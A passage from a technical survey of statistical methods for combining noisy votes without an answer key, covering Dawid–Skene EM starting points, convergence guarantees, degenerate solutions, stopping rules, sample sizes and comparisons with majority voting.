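p = (M − (1−θ)) / (2θ − 1)

If the true answer is 1 on 80% of questions (θ = 0.8), a voter who answers 1 on 74% of questions (M = 0.74) has an estimated reliability of (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9. The method estimates θ from how the share of votes for 1 varies across questions. The formula divides by zero when the two answers are equally common, and it is unreliable near that point. If θ = 0.52, an error of 0.01 in M changes the estimated reliability by 0.25. Pairwise agreement is therefore a safer starting point for most two-answer questions.

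### The three-group spectral method

Estimating confusion matrices requires more than pairwise statistics. Suppose three equally good voters each answer A on 60% of questions, and any two of them both answer A on 40%. These rates would occur if A were correct on half the questions and each voter answered A on 80% of those and 40% of the rest. They would also occur if A were correct on only 20% of questions and each voter answered A on all of those and half of the rest. The two cases can be distinguished by how often all three voters answer A, which is 28.8% of questions in the first case and 30.0% in the second.

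The spectral method of Zhang and colleagues uses such three-way statistics for any number of voters and answers:

1. Divide the voters at random into three groups. For each question, average the votes within each group, which gives K numbers per group, one for each possible answer. A missing vote counts as zero for every answer.
2. Choose one group as the target. For each pair of groups, multiply every number for one by every number for the other, and average the products over all questions. This gives a K×K table for each pair.
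3. Use these tables to transform the averages of the two other groups so that, for each true answer, they have the same expected values as the target group's. All three groups now behave like repeated measurements of the target group.
4. Average the products again, first for the two transformed groups (a K×K table) and then for all three groups (a K×K×K table). In the long run, each table is a sum with one term for each true answer. The term contains how common that answer is and how the target group votes when it is correct.
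5. Find a change of coordinates that turns the K×K table into the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Apply the same change to the K×K×K table. The K terms now point in perpendicular directions.
6. Find these directions with the tensor power method, which repeatedly multiplies a trial direction by the K×K×K table and rescales it. Reverse the change of coordinates to get the group's voting pattern for each true answer.
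7. Name each pattern after the answer it contains most often. Then repeat steps 2 to 7 with each of the other groups as the target.
8. For each voter, average the products of their votes with the averages of a group they don't belong to. The voter's confusion matrix is now the only unknown in this table apart from how often they vote, so a matrix inversion and rescaling give the matrix.
9. Use these matrices as the starting point for EM.

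In step 8, sampling error can produce negative probabilities. Zhang and colleagues replace any entry below a small threshold (10⁻⁶ by default) with the threshold.

The method fails if a group can't distinguish two of the answers, because the table that step 3 inverts is then singular. The method is also inaccurate if a group can barely distinguish them. In the theorem that guarantees an accurate start, the number of questions grows with the 13th power of 1/σ, where σ measures how well the groups distinguish the answers. Halving σ therefore multiplies the number of questions by about 8,000. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from moments alone sometimes do worse than EM with several random starts, so they use these estimates only as a starting point.

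### How close the start must be

Their guarantee for EM requires every entry of every starting matrix to be within α of its true value, where:

α = the smaller of ρ/2 and ρD/16

ρ is a lower bound on the entries of the true matrices, and D measures how well the voters, on average, distinguish the two answers that are hardest to tell apart. For two answers and voters with a reliability of 0.8 who answer every question, ρ is 0.2 and D is 0.83, so α is about 0.01 and the starting estimate for each voter would have to be between 0.79 and 0.81. With enough voters and questions, one or more rounds of EM from such a start get every answer right with high probability.

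Gao and Zhou's condition is that the starting answer probabilities are wrong by no more than √(log m/m) on average, which is 0.083 for 1,000 questions and 0.030 for 10,000.

Their proof also shows why one good round can be enough. Each new reliability differs from the true one by at most the ordinary sampling error plus the average error in the starting answers. If both are small, every voter's weight is nearly correct. The next answer update adds up these weights over all the voters, so the probability of a wrong answer falls exponentially as informative voters are added. This is the best possible kind of rate, so further rounds may correct a few more answers but can't improve the rate. *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016) similarly shows that if the estimated confusion matrices approach the true ones as the data grow, the next answer update achieves the optimal error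 rate.

These theorems guarantee correct answers but don't show that EM has found the highest likelihood. They also depend heavily on an accurate starting point. Verma and colleagues note that this starting point has to come from a large batch of questions, which a streaming service doesn't have when it begins.

Lu and Zhou (2016) prove a result for hard answers under a much weaker condition on the starting point in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and Its Variants*. They represent each question as a point with one coordinate for every combination of voter and possible answer. The coordinate is 1 if the voter gave that answer and 0 otherwise. The loop starts with the majority's answers and computes the confusion matrices, which give a centre for each true answer. It then assigns each question to the nearest centre and repeats.

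Lu and Zhou describe three stages for clusters in general. The first round brings the error rate clearly below that of guessing, the next rounds each reduce it by a roughly constant factor, and the last rounds bring it to the best achievable level. With two symmetric, well-separated clusters, the starting point needs to be only slightly better than guessing. With more clusters, about 4 log m rounds are enough for m questions, or 37 rounds for 10,000 questions.

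For votes, their theorem requires the correct answer to get clearly more votes on average than any single wrong answer, which makes the majority vote a reasonable starting point. Unlike the guarantee of Zhang and colleagues, it allows voters who never make certain errors. The final share of wrong answers is at most e^(−Δ²/64), where Δ is the distance between the two closest centres. This bound is loose. For 50 voters with a reliability of 0.7 and two possible answers, Δ² is 16 and the bound is 78%, which is worse than guessing. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 920 such voters.

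The theorem therefore shows that majority-vote starts work for large crowds, but it guarantees little for small ones. In the ten-question example, using hard answers never corrected the majority's four mistakes. Sinha and colleagues prove that their hard updates approach a local maximum at a steady rate once they are near it, but this doesn't imply that the answers are correct.

### How much the start matters in practice

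Zhang and colleagues compared the spectral start with a majority-vote start, using the same EM updates for both. The simulations had 100 voters and 1,000 two-answer questions. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers:

| Votes | Questions | Spectral start | Majority start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 20% of possible votes | 1,000 | 7.64 | 7.65 |
| Simulated, 50% of possible votes | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
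| Simulated, all votes | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bird species | 108 | 10.09 | 11.11 |
| Whether one text implies another | 800 | 7.12 | 7.12 |
| Document quality | 19,033 | 29.80 | 30.02 |
| Dog breeds | 807 | 16.89 | 16.66 |
| Web search results | 2,665 | 15.86 | 15.74 |

The majority-vote and spectral starts give very similar results. The largest gap in the table, on bird species, is about one question. In the first simulation, the majority's answers were wrong on 18.85% of questions, more than twice the 8.3% that Gao and Zhou's condition allows. EM still did just as well from those answers as from the spectral start. The theoretical conditions are therefore sufficient but far from necessary, and the majority-vote start is usually good enough.

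The results also show that stopping after a single update is riskier in practice than in theory. On three of the real datasets, the threshold for small matrix entries affected the error rate after one update from the spectral start but made little difference after convergence.

Baharad and colleagues compared likelihoods instead. In their trials with 500 voters, the fitted reliabilities had a higher likelihood than the true ones 99.1% of the time, which they take as strong evidence that their procedure usually finds the highest likelihood. It certainly didn't find it in the other 0.9% of trials, where the true reliabilities had a higher likelihood than the fitted ones. But this test is easy to pass, because the 500 estimates can fit the noise. The best fit would typically have a log-likelihood about 250 higher than the true values, so a local maximum 100 below the best could still pass.

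Rozza and colleagues tested whether the starting point affects EM's solution, using answers from nine language models to 1,560 questions. They ran EM from 25 starting points on each of ten random halves of the questions. Four starts gave every model the same reliability (0.3, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.9), one used each model's agreement with the most popular answer, and 20 used random reliabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. When each model supplied eight sampled answers per question, 247 of the 250 runs reached the same solution as the default start of 0.6. The other three, all from random starts, ended at a far lower likelihood, with accuracy as low as 8.5%. This is strong evidence about one set of models, but the 250 runs are not independent because the ten halves overlap heavily.

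### When the highest likelihood is wrong

With only one answer per model, the starting point mattered much more:

| Start | Runs that reached the default solution |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6 or 0.9 for every model | 30 of 30 |
| Agreement with the most popular answer | 10 of 10 |
| Random | 144 of 200 |
| 0.3 for every model | 0 of 10 |

All the other runs reached the degenerate solution, which gets only about 9% of answers right. Its log-likelihood was 33 to 114 higher than the default solution's, so anyone who tried several starting points and kept the solution with the highest likelihood would have chosen it.

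In the degenerate solution, the best models have very low reliabilities, so their votes count against the answers they chose. Rozza and colleagues explain a similar failure in groups of three models as a "shared miss", in which the fit treats nearly all the models as wrong at once. A hypothetical question with nine models shows how low reliabilities can fit the votes better than higher ones. Suppose five models answer A, three answer B and one answers C, and these are the only candidate answers. If every model has a reliability of 0.55, A is the most probable answer, and the probability of these votes, averaged over the three candidates, is 0.000051. If every reliability is 0.1, C is the most probable answer, and the average rises to 0.000059.

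The low reliability fits better because three models gave the same wrong answer. The one-coin model spreads errors evenly between the two wrong answers, so with a reliability of 0.55, each vote for B has a probability of 0.225 when A is correct. With a reliability of 0.1, a vote for B has a probability of 0.45 when C is correct. If the four wrong votes had split two and two, the votes would have been about twice as probable under the higher reliability as under the lower one.

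Rozza and colleagues exclude unanimous questions because a question with only one candidate answer provides no information in their model. This probably makes the problem worse. With a fixed list of four options, nine identical votes would be strong evidence against the idea that nearly every model is usually wrong.

Likelihood is thus a good way to compare solutions only to the extent that the error model is right. The default start of 0.6 succeeded here because it led EM to a solution in which the good models beat chance, even though another solution fitted the votes better. It is better to state the assumption that good models beat chance, reject solutions that violate it, and then use likelihood to choose among the rest. If a rejected solution has a clearly higher likelihood, the error model is probably wrong, and the analyst should look for shared errors before trusting any solution.

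The degenerate fits were also easy to spot without an answer key. In the test with groups of three models, these fits matched the most popular answer on only 17% of questions on average, compared with 67% for the other fits. A threshold of 40% agreement caught 54 of the 58 groups with degenerate fits and wrongly flagged two of the other 26. A low agreement rate is a good reason to check the fit, but it doesn't prove failure, because weighting is meant to overrule the majority sometimes.

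### Stopping rules

Published analyses use several stopping rules. *Unequal Voices* stops when the log-likelihood changes by less than 10⁻⁶ between rounds. Rozza and colleagues stop when no reliability estimate changes by more than 10⁻⁷, or after 200 rounds. *SkillAggregation* also uses both a threshold for the largest change and a maximum number of rounds.

The rule must use the log-likelihood, not the likelihood. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) describes its rule as a change in likelihood of less than 10⁻⁶, which, taken literally, would stop almost any analysis after one round. Even in the ten-question example, the probability of the whole vote table never rises above about 10⁻⁹, so it could never change by as much as 10⁻⁶.

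The estimates can still be far from their limit when the latest change is small. Near a local maximum, each change is usually a roughly constant fraction r of the one before, so the remaining distance is about r/(1−r) times the latest change. In the ten-question example, r is about 0.27 for Voter 5's reliability, so the remaining distance is less than half the latest change. If the voters are weak and r is 0.99, the remaining distance is about 99 times the latest change. A tolerance of 0.001 could then stop the updates while a reliability is still about 0.1 from its limit.

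Extra rounds are cheap for most vote tables, so the following rules are deliberately strict:

1. Stop when no reliability or answer probability changes by more than 10⁻⁶. Set a limit of 1,000 rounds, and treat any run that reaches it as unfinished.
2. Check that the log-likelihood (plus the log of the prior, if there is one) never falls by more than rounding error. A larger fall means there is a mistake in the code.
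3. Start one run from agreement with the majority and about 20 from random reliabilities above chance. For confusion matrices, add a spectral start if every answer is reasonably common.
4. Treat two runs as the same solution if their log-likelihoods differ by less than 0.001 and their answers match. If different solutions have similar likelihoods, report the questions on which they disagree.

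## How many voters and questions are needed

A well-chosen starting point can't make up for too few votes. Each voter's weight depends on their estimated reliability, which becomes more accurate as they answer more questions. The method then combines the weighted votes on each question, so having more voters per question improves the answers.

A simulation by Li and Yu separates the effect of adding questions from the effect of adding voters. They started with 31 voters and 200 questions, each with three possible answers, and compared their own method, which estimates the voters' reliabilities, with a rule that is given the true ones. Adding questions lowered their method's error rate but left the other rule's unchanged. Adding voters lowered both error rates. Extra questions can only remove the errors that come from wrong weights.

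### How precisely we can estimate a reliability

If we knew the true answers, we could estimate a voter's reliability from m questions with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/m). For a voter with a reliability of 0.7, whose correct log-odds weight is 0.85, this gives:

| Questions answered | Standard error | Reliability within one standard error | Log-odds weight over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0.22 to 1.70 |
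| 100 | 0.046 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.64 to 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.78 to 0.92 |

After ten questions, the estimated weight could easily be a quarter or double what it should be. Its standard error is about 1/√(mp(1−p)), which grows as p approaches 0 or 1. With 100 questions, the estimated reliability of a voter at 0.95 has about half the standard error of one at 0.7 (0.022 instead of 0.046), but the estimated weight has about twice the standard error (0.46 instead of 0.22).

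In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou prove that EM can reach this best case without an answer key. With enough voters and questions, nearly every estimated answer is correct, so the estimates of voter reliability are almost the same as they would be with a key.

Small groups do much worse. Suppose three voters have the same reliability p, and let t = 2p−1 be their margin over chance, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect voter. Applying the usual rules for combining errors to the three-voter formula gives a standard error of:

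√(3 − 2t² − t⁴) ÷ (4t√m)

When three voters with accuracy 0.7 answer the same 100 questions, the standard error of each voter's estimated accuracy is 0.102 without an answer key and 0.046 with one. Getting the same precision without the key therefore takes about five times as many questions. For three voters with accuracy 0.6, it takes about 19 times as many.

The hardest cases involve one excellent voter among weak ones. Suppose Voter 1 is always right and Voters 2 and 3 have a reliability of 0.6. Voter 1 then agrees with each of the others on 60% of questions. Those rates would be the same if Voter 1 had a reliability of 0.9 and the others 0.625. Only the agreement between Voters 2 and 3 differs, at 52% in the first case and 53.1% in the second. That difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 8,000 shared questions.

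Bonald and Combes use pairs of cases like this to prove a limit that applies to every method. To estimate all the margins to within ε, the number of questions must grow as 1/(α²a⁴ε²), where α is the share of questions that each voter answers and a is the geometric mean of the second- and third-largest margins in the group. Halving α quadruples the number of questions needed, because two voters both answer only a fraction α² of them. Halving a multiplies the number by 16. Having one very reliable voter doesn't help, because we need two other good voters to estimate that voter's margin.

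### Crowd quality and the error rate

To describe how fast the answers improve as voters are added, Gao and Zhou measure the quality of a crowd by ν, the average of (2p−1)². It is 0 if everyone guesses and 1 if each voter is either always right or always wrong.

The square comes from the weighted vote. A voter near chance has a log-odds weight of about 2(2p−1), and their votes favor the correct answer by a margin of 2p−1. On average, each vote therefore adds about 2(2p−1)² to the correct side. With n voters, this advantage grows in proportion to n, while the random variation around it grows only as √n, so errors become exponentially rare. For n voters who all answer every question, Gao and Zhou's bound is:

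share of wrong answers ≤ e^(−nν/2)

This bound is too pessimistic for uniformly good crowds because ν can't exceed 1. Ten voters with a reliability of 0.99 have a ν of 0.96, which gives a bound of 0.8%, although such a group would almost never be wrong. Gao and Zhou therefore add a second exponent. If μ is the average reliability, counting any voter below one half as 1−p, the second exponent is:

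D = (2μ−1) × log(μ/(1−μ))

For the ten excellent voters, D is 4.5. The bound depends on the larger of ν and D. The paper multiplies both by n/2, which is too much for D. With 100 voters of reliability 0.6, the resulting bound is 1.7% wrong answers, but even the best rule gets 2.2% wrong, and the discrepancy grows with more voters. Multiplying D by n/4 instead gives a valid bound when reliabilities are equal and known. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) derives a closely related measure for known reliabilities, called the "committee potential". It is the sum of each voter's log-odds weight times p−½, and the error rate falls exponentially as it increases.

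Gao and Zhou also prove that no method can improve on the form of these exponents. When ν is below one half, every method has an expected error rate of at least e^(−6nν)/2,128 on some crowd of that quality. When μ is at least 0.75, the corresponding lower bound is e^(−8nD)/8. Every crowd meets at least one of these conditions. The constants in the exponents of the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 12 or more, so the bounds are of little use for choosing a number of voters.

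*Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* closes this gap. Its exponent for the one-coin model with two answers is:

I = average of −log(2√(p(1−p)))

To get the share of wrong answers down to ε, we need about log(1/ε)/I voters. Here are the results for two crowds with the same average reliability:

| | Everyone at 0.6 | A quarter at 0.9, the rest guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Average reliability | 0.60 | 0.60 |
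| Crowd quality ν | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Exact exponent I | 0.020 | 0.128 |
| Voters needed for 1% errors | 226 | 37 |

The second crowd needs only a sixth as many voters, provided the analyst can tell which voters are good. The formula is exact only for large groups and overestimates the number needed in small ones. For voters who are each right 80% of the time, it gives 21 voters to reach 1% errors, but the jury theorem calculation at the start showed that 13 are enough.

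The theorem of Gao and Zhou covers few real vote tables. With n = 100 voters, it requires the number of questions m to be at least n² log m, or about 117,000. It also requires ν to be at least (log m + log n)/n, which is 0.163 at that size. The first crowd's ν is well below this and the second's is just below it. The restrictions described earlier also apply. The two answers can't be equally common, and the permitted range for the projection limit λ requires even more questions (about four million for voters at 0.75).

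Errors can still fall exponentially even when these conditions are far from met. In the earlier simulations by Zhang and colleagues, which had only 1,000 questions for 100 voters, each extra vote per question removed roughly 7% to 9% of the remaining errors.

### Several possible answers

When questions have more than two possible answers, the number of voters and questions needed depends on the pair of answers that voters find hardest to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues measure how well one voter separates answers k and l by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rows for k and l in the voter's confusion matrix. This divergence is the average amount one vote adds to the log-odds of k over l when k is correct. They multiply it by the share of questions the voter answers, then average over voters. D̄ is the smallest such average over all pairs of answers.

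The number of voters must grow as 1/D̄. Apart from logarithmic factors, that many voters are also enough to get every answer right, if there are enough questions. With fewer than 1/(4D̄) voters, every method gets at least a fixed share of the questions wrong for some set of true answers, even when given all the confusion matrices.

Suppose voters always recognise A but can barely distinguish B from C, choosing correctly between them 55% of the time. D̄ is then 0.1 × log(0.55/0.45) = 0.02, and 1/(4D̄) is about 12. Twelve voters would get about 37% of the B and C questions wrong, even though they always recognise A. If each voter answered only a fifth of the questions, 1/(4D̄) would rise to about 62 voters, which is still about 12 votes per question.

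Rare answers also make the matrices harder to estimate. The squared error of a row shrinks at best in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of questions with that true answer that the voter answered. If a voter answers 200 questions and the true answer is C for 5% of them, the row for C is estimated from ten questions, as in the first line of the table of standard errors.

The one-coin model needs far fewer questions. The number of questions required by its guarantee grows with the inverse sixth power of the third-best voter's distance from chance, so halving that distance multiplies the number by 64. The guarantee for the spectral start has an inverse 13th power instead.

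### Assigning questions and passing messages

In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011), Karger, Oh and Shah study which voters should answer which questions. They assume that each voter on a crowdsourcing site answers one batch of r questions and never returns. Each question has two possible answers and goes to ℓ voters. They assign the questions by giving each question ℓ slots and each voter r slots, then pairing question slots with voter slots at random. A voter can get the same question twice, but this is rare in a large job.

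Their method codes the two answers as +1 and −1. It keeps two numbers, called messages, for every vote. One runs from the voter to the question and measures trust in the voter, and the other runs back and measures the evidence on the answer. The voters' messages start as random numbers with an average of 1. Each round then has two steps:

1. The message from a question to a voter is the sum of the other voters' votes on that question, each multiplied by that voter's message.
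2. The message from a voter to a question is the sum, over the voter's other questions, of their vote times that question's message.

Suppose a voter answered +1 and −1 to two other questions, whose messages are 3 and −2. The voter's new message is (+1)(3) + (−1)(−2) = 5. Trust in this voter is high because both votes matched the evidence from other voters. After the last round, each question gets the answer with the larger weighted vote.

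Each message excludes the vote it will help to judge, so voters can't gain trust by agreeing with themselves, as they can when they are scored against a majority that includes them. Without that exclusion, the two steps would be power iteration, a standard way to find the strongest pattern in a table of numbers. In simulations, the two versions were about equally accurate.

Let q be the average of (2p−1)² over the whole population of voters. If each voter answers at least 1 + 1/q questions and there are enough questions, the method keeps the error rate below ε with this many votes per question:

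(32/q) × log(2/ε)

No method can reach an error rate of ε for every crowd of quality q with fewer than (1/(2q)) × log(1/(2ε)) votes per question, as long as q is at most 2/3. The proof uses a crowd in which a share q of voters are always right and the rest guess. If a question goes only to guessers, any method has a 50% chance of getting it wrong, so with ℓ votes per question the error rate is at least ½(1−q)^ℓ. For q = 0.3 and a target error rate of 1%, this argument requires at least 11 votes per question, while the guarantee requires 565. The useful part of the result is that halving the crowd's quality doubles the number of votes needed.

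Smaller batches need more votes because they give less information about each voter. For batches of r questions, the factor of 32 in the guarantee becomes 24 + 8/((r−1)q). If q = 0.05, this factor is 32 for batches of 21 questions and 184 for batches of two, so batches of two need nearly six times as many votes.

### When iteration does not help

Below a certain threshold, repeated rounds make the answers worse. The threshold is:

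(ℓ−1)(r−1)q² = 1

Each entry in the vote table combines a regular pattern, set by the true answer and the voter's margin, with random noise. The pattern's strength is about √(ℓrq) and the noise's is about (ℓr)^¼, so the pattern stands out when ℓrq² is well above 1. Below the threshold, Karger and colleagues found that their method's error rate rose with every round, so it was better to stop after the first, which is essentially a majority vote. They saw similar behavior with EM.

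In a simulation with 1,000 questions, q = 0.3 and equal ℓ and r, the predicted threshold was 4.3 votes per question, and the method began to beat majority vote at five. Karger and colleagues also asked 28 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to make 50 color comparisons. They estimated q at 0.175, which gives a predicted threshold of about five votes per question, but the method began to beat majority vote only at about eight. At eight votes, the product (ℓ−1)(r−1)q² was about 2.9, so aiming for at least 3 is prudent for a small job.

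The message-passing method itself is a risky choice for ordinary vote tables. Zhang and colleagues tested it on votes about whether one text implies another, and it got 39.8% of answers wrong, compared with 7.1% for EM. It had performed nearly as well as EM on simulated votes, and they suspect that the real votes violated its idealized assumptions. The theory is more useful for deciding how to assign questions than for analysing the answers.

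Karger and colleagues prove that if voters never return, sending extra voters only to disputed questions can't improve how the number of votes needed scales for the worst crowds. Mixing in gold questions can't improve the scaling either, though both methods may reduce the number of votes by a constant factor. The result doesn't apply to a lasting panel, where we can find the best voters and give them more questions.

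### Planning a fixed budget

With a fixed number of votes, recruiting more voters leaves fewer votes from each. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), which combines pairwise comparisons from several judges, found that adding judges could make the ranking worse when there were few comparisons in total but improved it when there were many. The number of voters should therefore grow with the total number of votes.

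The following procedure is for two-answer questions and the one-coin model:

1. **Run a pilot.** For example, have ten voters from the intended crowd answer the same 100 questions, and fit their reliabilities. Average (2p−1)² to estimate q, then correct for sampling error, which makes even guessers look informative. If the raw average is q̂ and each voter answered m questions, use (mq̂−1)/(m−1). This corrects only for the best-case error, so treat the result as optimistic.
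2. **Choose the votes per question.** Average 2√(p(1−p)) over the pilot voters, call the result b, and use log(1/ε) ÷ log(1/b) votes. Averaging before taking the logarithm allows for questions that happen to get weak voters. If half the voters are at 0.9 and half at 0.6, b is 0.79, so 1% errors require 20 votes per question and 5% errors require 13. A budget of 10,000 votes then covers 500 or 769 questions.
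3. **Choose the questions per voter.** Aim for about 100, and treat 20 as the minimum. When the price per vote is fixed, larger batches cost nothing extra until voters get tired or careless.
4. **Check the threshold.** Make (ℓ−1)(r−1)q² at least 3. If everyone is at 0.6 and each question gets ten votes, each voter must answer about 210 questions. With 10,000 votes, that means about 48 voters, whereas 500 voters with 20 questions each would be far below the threshold.
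5. **Compare crowds by quality per unit of cost.** Karger and colleagues show that the best choice is the crowd with the highest q divided by price per vote. Voters at 0.9 have 16 times the q of voters at 0.6, so they are worth up to 16 times the price.
6. **If a pilot is impossible, increase the votes in stages.** Assume q = ½ and collect two separate sets of votes on all the questions, each large enough for that q. If the two sets of answers agree on at least a share 1−2ε of the questions, stop. Otherwise halve the assumed q and repeat. Karger and colleagues show that this multiplies the cost by no more than a constant factor.

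## Comparing the result with majority voting

Majority vote estimates no parameters, so it works on a single question and needs no error model or starting point. Dawid–Skene methods estimate at least one number per voter, which helps only if voters differ in reliability. If all voters are equally reliable and err independently, their log-odds weights are equal and majority vote is the best rule.

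Estimated weights can make the result less accurate than majority voting. Suppose three voters each have a reliability of 0.7, so their majority is right 78% of the time. If a small set of questions leads to estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the first voter gets a weight of 2.20 and the other two have a combined weight of 0.81. The first voter then decides every question, and accuracy falls to 70%.

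### What unequal voters are worth

We can estimate how much majority vote loses by ignoring differences between voters. Let t again be a voter's margin over chance, 2p−1, and count each correct vote as +1 and each wrong vote as −1. For n voters not far from chance, the majority's total averages n × (average t), with random variation of about √n. The best weights are roughly proportional to t. They give a total that averages n × (average t²), with variation of about √(n × average t²). Comparing the two ratios of signal to noise shows that a majority of n voters is about as accurate as the best weighted vote of this many voters from the same crowd:

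n × (average t)² ÷ (average t²)

| Crowd | Average t | Average t² | Voters that majority vote effectively uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.6, half at 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Half at 0.7, half guessing | 0.2 | 0.08 | 50% |
| A quarter at 0.7, the rest guessing | 0.1 | 0.04 | 25% |
| Half at 0.7, half at 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 10% |

Small differences in skill therefore give weighted voting little advantage over majority voting. The advantage is larger when some voters guess, and largest when some are usually wrong, because the best weights treat those voters' choices as evidence against the answers they chose, while majority voting counts them in favor.

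### A few experts in a large crowd

Suppose a crowd contains 10 perfect voters and 90 who guess. The experts start the correct answer off with 10 votes, and it needs more than 40 of the 90 guesses to win. The number of correct guesses averages 45 with a standard deviation of 4.7, so the majority is wrong about 15% of the time. More guessers make it worse:

| Experts | Guessers | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
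| 10 | 40 | 6% |
| 10 | 90 | 15% |
| 10 | 990 | 38% |
| 10 | 9,990 | 46% |

If a crowd of n contains k perfect voters and the rest guess at random, the correct answer gets k/2 votes more than half on average, and the guesses typically shift that count by about √(n−k)/2. Majority vote works only if k is large compared with √n. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou prove this for growing crowds in which the number of perfect voters is a fixed power of n. As n grows, the majority's error rate approaches zero if the power is above one half, 16% if it is exactly one half, and 50% if it is below one half.

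Their bound for Dawid–Skene in the same setting falls exponentially with the number of experts, given enough questions. The bound doesn't cover a crowd with so few experts, but the ten experts are easy to find. An expert agrees with the majority on 85% of questions and a guesser on about 52%. If there are enough questions to measure these rates well, the starting weights are about 1.8 for experts and 0.1 for guessers. The ten experts outweigh the guessers on almost every question after one answer update.

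### When specialists mislead the weights

Gao and Zhou also describe a case, constructed by Nihar Shah, in which majority voting does better. There are two types of question and two equal groups of voters. Each group is right 80% of the time on its own type and guesses on the other. One type makes up only about √m of the m questions.

On both types of question, half the voters are informed and the average reliability is 0.65, so with n voters, majority vote has an error rate of at most e^(−n/25) with high probability. But if questions far outnumber voters, Dawid–Skene has at least a 30% chance of making at least one error for every eight rare questions, and adding voters doesn't remove these errors.

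A calculation with 100 voters and 10,000 questions shows why. Let 1,000 of the questions be of the rare type, which is more than in the theorem. Group 1 knows the common type and Group 2 the rare one. If we start from the majority's answers, which are almost all correct, Group 1 scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77, and Group 2 scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. The updates then go as follows:

| | Weight of a Group 1 voter | Weight of a Group 2 voter | Rare questions wrong |
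|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 0.06% |
| After 1 round | 1.21 | 0.12 | 34% |
| After 2 rounds | 1.24 | 0.04 | 45% |
| After 3 rounds | 1.24 | 0.01 | 48% |

On a rare question, a guess from Group 1 has ten times the weight of an informed vote from Group 2. Once guesses have led to wrong answers on a third of the rare questions, the method counts Group 2's correct votes there as errors and lowers its weight further. In the end, nearly half the rare answers are wrong, or about 5% of all answers. Majority vote gets about six of the 10,000 answers wrong. The fitted probabilities don't reveal the errors, since the probability on a typical rare question is above 99% whether the answer is right or wrong.

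If the two types were equally common, both groups would score about 0.65 and get equal weights, so the result would match majority vote. Confusion matrices don't solve the problem, because they separate questions by their true answer and not by the skill they require. Gao and Zhou suggest estimating a hidden area of expertise for each voter, but they leave open whether this would have any guarantee. If the analyst can recognise the two types, it is simpler to fit each type separately, so each group gets high weights where it is competent.

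The votes on genuine smiles, where EM did worse than majority vote, may be a real instance.

### Simulated crowds

In the simulations by Baharad and colleagues with reliabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, majority vote did much worse than either Grofman and Feld's single weighted pass or the full alternating updates. With many voters, the approximate shares of correct answers were:

| Questions | Majority vote | One weighted pass | Alternating updates |
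|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Even ten questions are enough for a large gain here, because the voters are so unequal.

The accuracy of majority voting stays at 0.69 however many voters there are. In these crowds of n voters, the average reliability exceeds one half by only about 0.2/√n, so the correct answer's expected lead and the random variation around it both grow in proportion to √n. This is an extreme test, since nearly half the voters are usually wrong. When Baharad and colleagues drew reliabilities between 0.1 and 1 instead, majority voting also approached perfect accuracy as the crowd grew. It is right about 84% of the time with 100 such voters and about 99% with 500. Weighting the votes through alternating updates came close to perfect accuracy with far fewer voters, but it wasn't essential for these crowds.

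A simulation from June 2026 has a more ordinary crowd. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, studied how to label products on shop receipts for price statistics. Voters accept or reject a proposed category for each product name. The simulated crowd had five good voters (0.85 to 0.97), five mediocre ones (0.58 to 0.72) and two bad ones (0.35 to 0.50). They voted on 1,500 items, and each item got three, five or seven votes. The gains of Dawid–Skene over majority vote, across the different numbers of votes, were:

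| Crowd | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Good, mediocre and bad voters | 6 to 7 |
| No bad voters | 3.0 to 3.5 |
| Voters who miss valid items more often than they accept invalid ones | 8.7 to 10.8 |

About half of Dawid–Skene's gain over majority voting remains without the bad voters, so it doesn't depend entirely on reversing their votes. The gain is largest when voters lean towards one answer, a bias that confusion matrices can correct but majority voting can't.

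Beskorovainyi also tested a simple weighting rule from a working labeling system. Each voter starts with a weight of 1, gains 0.1 for agreeing with the weighted vote and loses 0.1 for disagreeing, within limits of 0 and 2. This rule was as accurate as majority vote with three votes per item, and only about two points better with seven, because good and mediocre voters all end up at the limit of 2. A voter who agrees 65% of the time gains 0.03 per vote on average and reaches the limit after about 33 votes, and with three votes per item each voter casts about 375. Log-odds weights would give a voter of reliability 0.91 nearly four times the weight of one at 0.65.

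Beskorovainyi attributes Dawid–Skene's advantage over majority voting to its full error profile for each voter. In the main simulation, however, each voter was equally reliable whichever answer was true, so a single log-odds weight per voter would have done about as well. The full profile matters in the version where voters' error rates depend on the true answer.

Better labels also led to better classifiers. Beskorovainyi trained two kinds of model on the aggregated labels and tested them against correct labels. The scores are F1, which combines the share of valid items found with the share of accepted items that are valid. With three votes per item, the more accurate kind of model scored 0.956 when trained on majority labels, 0.973 on Dawid–Skene labels and 0.997 on correct labels. The choice of labels changed the weaker kind's score by less than 0.01. The simulated voters had constant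 reliabilities and independent errors, as Dawid–Skene assumes, so gains with real voters may well be smaller.

### Votes from people

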